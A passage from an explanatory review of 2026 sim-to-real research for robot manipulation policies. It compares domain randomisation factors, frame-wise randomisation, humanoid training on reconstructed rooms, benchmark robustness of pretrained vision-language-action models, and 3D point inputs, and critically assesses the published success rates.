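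In real trials where held objects blocked the cameras on the robot's wrists, the gaze system, which doesn't use those cameras, succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 22% for a policy that relies on them. When the wrist cameras had a clear view, the rates were 69% and 64%. These results show that directed gaze can help with one kind of occlusion, but they don't measure whether it helps the robot tell look-alikes apart. The system selects its targets by name, and a name such as "cup" doesn't specify which of two identical cups to look at.

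## Large manipulation policies and humanoids trained on renders in 2026

A vision-language-action model is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "stack the bowls", and outputs robot actions. It is usually first trained on images and text from the internet, then on recorded robot demonstrations. Because it is an end-to-end policy, nobody can inspect its estimate of where the bowls are, but it must still infer their positions from pixels.

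These models were trained on far more varied images than the 2017 localiser was. The 2026 experiments suggest that this pretraining helps them cope with changes such as a new lamp or tablecloth, but that a model fine-tuned on renders that were not randomised can still fail on a real table.

### Five factors on a two-arm robot

*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* measures what each part of domain randomisation contributes. The researchers used OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model built on a 7-billion-parameter language model. A two-armed robot with one fixed camera had to press a bell, put a cup on a coaster, hit a block with a hammer, stack two bowls and pick up two bottles. For each task and training condition, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 100 simulated demonstrations and no real data, then ran it on the real robot. The study included more than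 10,000 real trials.

The training scenes could vary in five ways. Backgrounds came from a library of 11,000 textures and distractors from a set of 731 objects. The lights changed in colour, type, strength and position, the tabletop moved up or down by as much as 3 cm, and the camera moved by up to 1 cm. The simulated tests varied the same factors, using values not seen in training. The results table gives average success over the five tasks, calculated from the published rates.

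| Randomised in training | Altered simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.4% | 7.2% |
| Distractors | 21.8% | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Background | 27.4% | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 32.6% | 20.8% |
| Table height | 38.6% | 26.6% |
| Height, camera and distractors | 39.6% | 28.4% |
| Height, camera and lighting | 44.8% | 30.8% |
| Height, camera and background | 46.2% | 34.2% |
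| All five | 52.8% | 37.8% |

Moving the table by a few centimetres in training helped more than any change to colours or lights. This is surprising at first, because the real tests did not deliberately change the table height or the camera. They used one plain scene and four kinds of altered scene, with new tablecloths, coloured lamps in different places, replaced objects, or two to eight distractors. The published counts cover some of the training conditions in three of these scenes.

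| Randomised in training | Plain scene | New lighting | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5% | 8.8% | 4.3% |
| Lighting | 23.0% | 17.8% | 7.2% |
| Distractors | 14.0% | 8.7% | 9.5% |
| Table height | 42.0% | 31.2% | 16.0% |
| All five | 50.0% | 44.8% | 24.0% |

The model trained without randomisation failed seven times out of eight even in the plain scene, which had a white background, familiar objects and ordinary lighting. Most of the loss therefore came from moving to a real camera and table, before anyone changed the scene. Under new lighting, a model trained with varied table heights did much better than one trained with varied lights.

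According to the paper, spatial variation ties the model's movements more closely to what the camera shows. If the table is always at the same height, a model can learn to lower the gripper by a fixed amount. A simpler explanation is that the real table and camera were not exactly where the simulator had put them. The 2017 localiser, trained with a fixed table height, had the same weakness. The study could have separated the two explanations by measuring the real positions and correcting the simulator, but it did not.

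The ranking also depends on the chosen ranges. A camera shift of 1 cm and a library of 11,000 textures are not equal amounts of variation, and a narrower texture library or a wider camera range could change the order. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so small differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance. The large differences between lighting, camera position and table height are more convincing because they appear in most of the tasks.

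Distractors remained the hardest change to handle. Randomising them alone raised success in cluttered scenes only from 4.3% to 9.5%, and even the model trained with all five factors randomised never hit the block with the hammer when distractors were present. In the 2017 experiment, leaving distractors out of training had hurt performance more than any other omission. The 2017 localiser trained on thousands of separately drawn scenes, whereas each model here saw only 100 arrangements of clutter per task.

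### Better renders and practice in simulation

The group also varied render quality while keeping all five kinds of randomisation, and quality evidently still mattered. Average real-world success was about 15% with a basic renderer, 30% with ray tracing, and 38% with ray tracing that used more light samples, longer light paths and noise removal. The paper describes the improvement from 30% to 38% as marginal, but success on the cup task rose from 23% to 41% between the same two settings.

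A model trained in a simulator with about half a percent of normal gravity and almost no friction still succeeded in about 30% of real trials. The model learns by copying arm movements, and many of the movements needed to reach an object are probably much the same even when the physics is wrong.

A separate experiment added reinforcement learning, in which the model practises in simulation and learns from its successes and failures. After training on demonstrations from unvaried scenes, the model had an average real-world success rate of 5.6%. Practice in the same scenes, with no added variety in lights, textures or camera positions, raised this to 33.4%, and practice in randomised scenes raised it to 42.8%. The paper attributes the first gain to stronger generalisation. Practice may also teach the model to recover after a poor movement, which demonstrations of successful runs rarely show.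 If so, some apparent failures of vision were small errors that the model had never learned to correct.

### A new scene at every frame

The results above come from episode-wise randomisation, in which the simulator picks a random background, camera position and set of lights once per demonstration. With frame-wise randomisation, it picks new ones at every step. The group kept table height and distractors fixed within each demonstration, because moving a table or an obstacle halfway through would change the task.

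| Factor | Real success, new draw per episode | Real success, new draw per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 20.8% | 26.7% |
| Background | 15.4% | 21.0% |
| Lighting | 12.9% | 13.7% |

Changing the background at every frame produced the largest single gain on the cup task, where success rose from 10.2% to 23.1%. According to *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, these changes keep the model from relying on a static scene and direct its attention to the relevant objects.

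The way the data are built suggests a more specific reason. OpenVLA-OFT receives one image at a time, so changing the background between frames affects it only by changing the set of training examples. With 100 demonstrations and one background each, every background appears with only one arrangement of the objects. A model could learn to associate a particular brick wall with a cup on the left, while making little use of the cup's own appearance. When the background changes at every frame, that shortcut no longer works.

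Frame-wise randomisation also produces many more backgrounds. A bell demonstration lasts 85 steps on average, so 100 demonstrations contain about 8,500 randomly drawn backgrounds, compared with 100 when each demonstration keeps a single background. The study does not replay each demonstration several times with a different fixed background each time, which would show how much of the gain comes from the number of backgrounds alone.

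### A humanoid in reconstructed rooms

*VLK* fine-tunes π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model, to control a walking humanoid, the Unitree G1. The researchers scanned several furniture layouts in a laboratory and an apartment with a phone and turned the scans into 3D scenes that can be rendered from any viewpoint. A program then generated 48,000 robot movements for each of the two environments, along with rendered images from the robot's head camera. The model learns to predict the next second of whole-body motion from one image and an instruction, and a separate controller carries out the motion without camera input.

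In the simulated test mentioned earlier, where the robot had to walk to an object in the laboratory scene, success rose from 41% without randomisation in training to 48% with camera variation, 87% with lighting variation and 90% with both. This is the most striking evidence for random lighting among these studies, but the test varied the same two factors as the training. It therefore shows that the model can learn to tolerate these changes when trained on them, but not how a model trained without them would perform under real lamps.

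The paper presents the fall from 90% to 41% as evidence that visual variation matters for transfer to the real robot, but it reports no real trials of a model trained without randomisation. It also shows the robot working under disco lights, without giving a success rate.

### Why lighting and camera position change places

Camera variation added almost 14 percentage points on the two-arm robot and 7 on the humanoid, while lighting variation added about 6 on the arms and 46 on the humanoid. The experiments differ in at least four ways that could explain this:

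- **The test conditions.** The humanoid's simulated test included changes in light that the unrandomised model had never seen. The two-arm robot faced moderate lighting changes on a real table, and these did less harm than new backgrounds or distractors.
- **The movement of the camera.** A humanoid's head camera moves with every step, so its training images already show each room from thousands of positions. The two-arm robot's camera is fixed, and without randomisation every training image has the same viewpoint.
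- **The required precision.** The humanoid only had to stop within half a metre of its target. Its camera angle varied by up to 3 degrees, which would misplace an object 2 m away by about 10 cm. That is harmless when walking to a chair but easily enough to miss a cup.
- **The source of the scenes.** A scanned room carries the lighting of the day on which someone scanned it. With only four layouts of the laboratory, a model trained without random lighting sees very little variety in brightness or shadow.

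None of these explanations has been tested directly, because the studies also used different models, tasks and ranges. But the humanoid's harder tasks give some support to the result for table height. The robot was much less reliable at lifting boxes from raised surfaces than from the floor. *VLK* attributes this partly to training movements that covered too few surface heights, a gap that randomizing the lighting would not have filled.

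### Pretrained models under graded changes

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LocoManiLab*, compared twelve policies on the same kind of humanoid, which makes it easier to see what pretraining contributes. Ten were vision-language-action models, one was built on a video model, and one was Diffusion Policy, a standard imitation-learning method. The group trained all twelve on simulated demonstrations and changed the look of the scenes only during testing.

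The changes came in three levels. The Low level replaced half of the eligible textures and altered the lights and shadows. Mid replaced more textures, changed how glossy materials looked and moved the camera by up to 1 cm and about 3 degrees. High added lens distortion, a different robot colour and up to three distractors. Distractors could be added to only 38 of the 100 tasks, so High was a limited test of clutter. The table gives percentage success rates for six of the policies on tasks and scenes from training.

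| Policy | Short tasks, no change | Low | Mid | High | Multi-step tasks, no change | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM0.5 | 90.1 | 89.3 | 86.9 | 83.0 | 65.7 | 42.5 |
| XR-1 | 85.2 | 90.0 | 85.4 | 70.5 | 75.1 | 39.5 |
| π0.5 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 81.7 | 78.8 | 51.0 | 34.1 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 75.3 | 59.8 | 54.1 | 20.7 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 70.7 | 67.5 | 65.4 | 61.6 | 36.7 | 22.1 |
| Diffusion Policy | 27.6 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

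On short tasks, new textures and lighting barely affected the best pretrained models, while Diffusion Policy lost almost two thirds of its successes. This is the best evidence here that large models are less affected by the problem. Their advantage shrank on tasks that combined several steps, where XR-1 lost nearly half of its successes at the High level. A small chance of failure at each step adds up over a longer task.

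π0.5 lost only about one percentage point on short tasks at Low, although the humanoid in the reconstructed laboratory started from the same model and failed most of its walks under changed lighting and camera settings. The difference may lie in the fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained π0.5 on many tasks and scenes, with data augmentation that cropped, rotated and recoloured the images. Their lighting changes may also have been milder. Pretraining does not seem to guarantee that a model stays robust after someone fine-tunes it on a narrow set of renders.

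Augmentation doesn't explain all the differences between models. DM0.5 and π0.5, which trained on cropped and rotated images, lost little at High, while XR-1, which trained only with colour changes, lost more. But GR00T N1.7 lost over 22 points even though it trained with crops and colour changes and kept its pretrained vision layers frozen. InternVLA-A1.5 trained without augmentation and lost only 9 points. Each result comes from one training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

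All twelve policies did badly in unfamiliar scenes. DM0.5 had the highest average, at 15.5%. Those scenes also involved new tasks, so the low scores can't be attributed to vision alone.

### Whether simulated scores predict real ones

Wang and colleagues also tested three policies on a real humanoid, with matching scenes in simulation. The robot had to open a fridge, carry a cup from a shelf to a desk and handle a box on a conveyor.

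| Policy | Average in simulation | Average on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| XR-1 | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Fast-WAM | 50.0% | 46.7% |

The three policies rank in the same order in simulation and on the real robot, which the group takes as support for using simulation to compare policies. This is weak evidence, because three policies would match in order by chance one time in six, and with ten real trials per task, second and third place are only two successes apart. On the cup task, Fast-WAM beat GR00T N1.7 in simulation but lost to it on the real robot.

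The comparison also does not test transfer, because the policies in the real trials learned from 50 real demonstrations per task, while those in simulation learned from simulated ones. The comparison suggests that a model that learns well in one setting also learns well in the other. The group did not run the Low, Mid and High changes on the real robot, so a good score at High is not yet evidence that a policy will cope with a real change of lighting.

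The two-arm study gives stronger evidence because the same trained models were tested in the altered simulation and on the real robot. Its ten training conditions rank in the same order in both, with real success 11 to 15 percentage points lower each time. A team could have chosen correctly between randomisation settings using the simulation results alone. The absolute scores were less reliable for individual tasks. With all five factors randomised, the hammer task succeeded 49% of the time in simulation and 11.5% on the real robot.

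The humanoid in *VLK* had an average success rate of 82.5% on the real robot and about 78% in simulation, across six tasks and two environments. The text mentions 120 real trials, but the counts in the results add up to 240. Raised surfaces caused the most trouble in both settings. The real and simulated results probably agree this closely in part because the training scenes were scans of the rooms used for the real tests, and an unscanned room would be a harder test.

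### Points instead of pixels, and a little real data

Another approach is to remove most of the appearance before the policy receives anything. Haldar, Johannsmeier and colleagues (2026), in *POINT BRIDGE*, give the policy a set of 3D points on the relevant objects and on the gripper, with no colours or background. In simulation, the points come from the object models. On the real robot, the system obtains them as follows:

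1. A vision-language model reads the instruction and names the relevant objects.
2. A second model finds each object in the image, and a third marks its outline and follows it from frame to frame.
3. A stereo camera and a depth network give the distance to each part of the object.
4. The system keeps 128 points per object and converts them to the robot's coordinates.

This brings back something close to a visual state estimator, since an engineer can see whether the points lie on the bowl. The networks that find the points learned from large image collections, so the robot only has to learn how to move from the renders.

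The tests used three tasks: putting a bowl on a plate, putting a mug on a plate and stacking bowls. The simulated training set had 1,200 demonstrations per task, which a program generated from 20 human ones. Some policies also trained on 45 real demonstrations per task. The table gives successes out of 90 real trials for policies trained on one task at a time.

| Training data | Images | Points |
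|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | 0 | 68 |
| Real only | 30 | 74 |
| Simulated and real | 33 | 88 |

With points, training on simulated demonstrations alone worked nearly as well as training on real ones, and mixing the two worked best. With images, adding simulated data hardly helped overall, and success on the bowl-and-plate task fell from 9 in 30 to 2 in 30. Haldar and colleagues suggest that their simulated scenes looked too different from the real ones for the mixture to work. They describe no domain randomisation for the image policies, so the zero in the first row is a result for unvaried renders and doesn't establish that points would beat well-randomised images.

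Removing irrelevant objects from the input was essential. With other objects in the background, the point policy's successes fell from 68 to 67, while those of a policy that received points from the whole scene fell from 27 to none. The filter works by object name, so it could not by itself choose between two identical bowls. The policy also receives no points from nearby obstacles, and the group acknowledges that this loss of context limits it in cluttered scenes.

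A policy that receives only points, with no colour or shadows, can still do worse when the simulated geometry differs from what the real camera captures. A real camera sees only the near side of a bowl, and when the simulated points covered the whole surface, successes fell from 68 to 25 in 90 trials. Training with eight different camera views, without matching the real one, gave 42 successes. Replacing the stereo system with an ordinary depth camera gave 40, because its measurements were noisier, especially on shiny objects.
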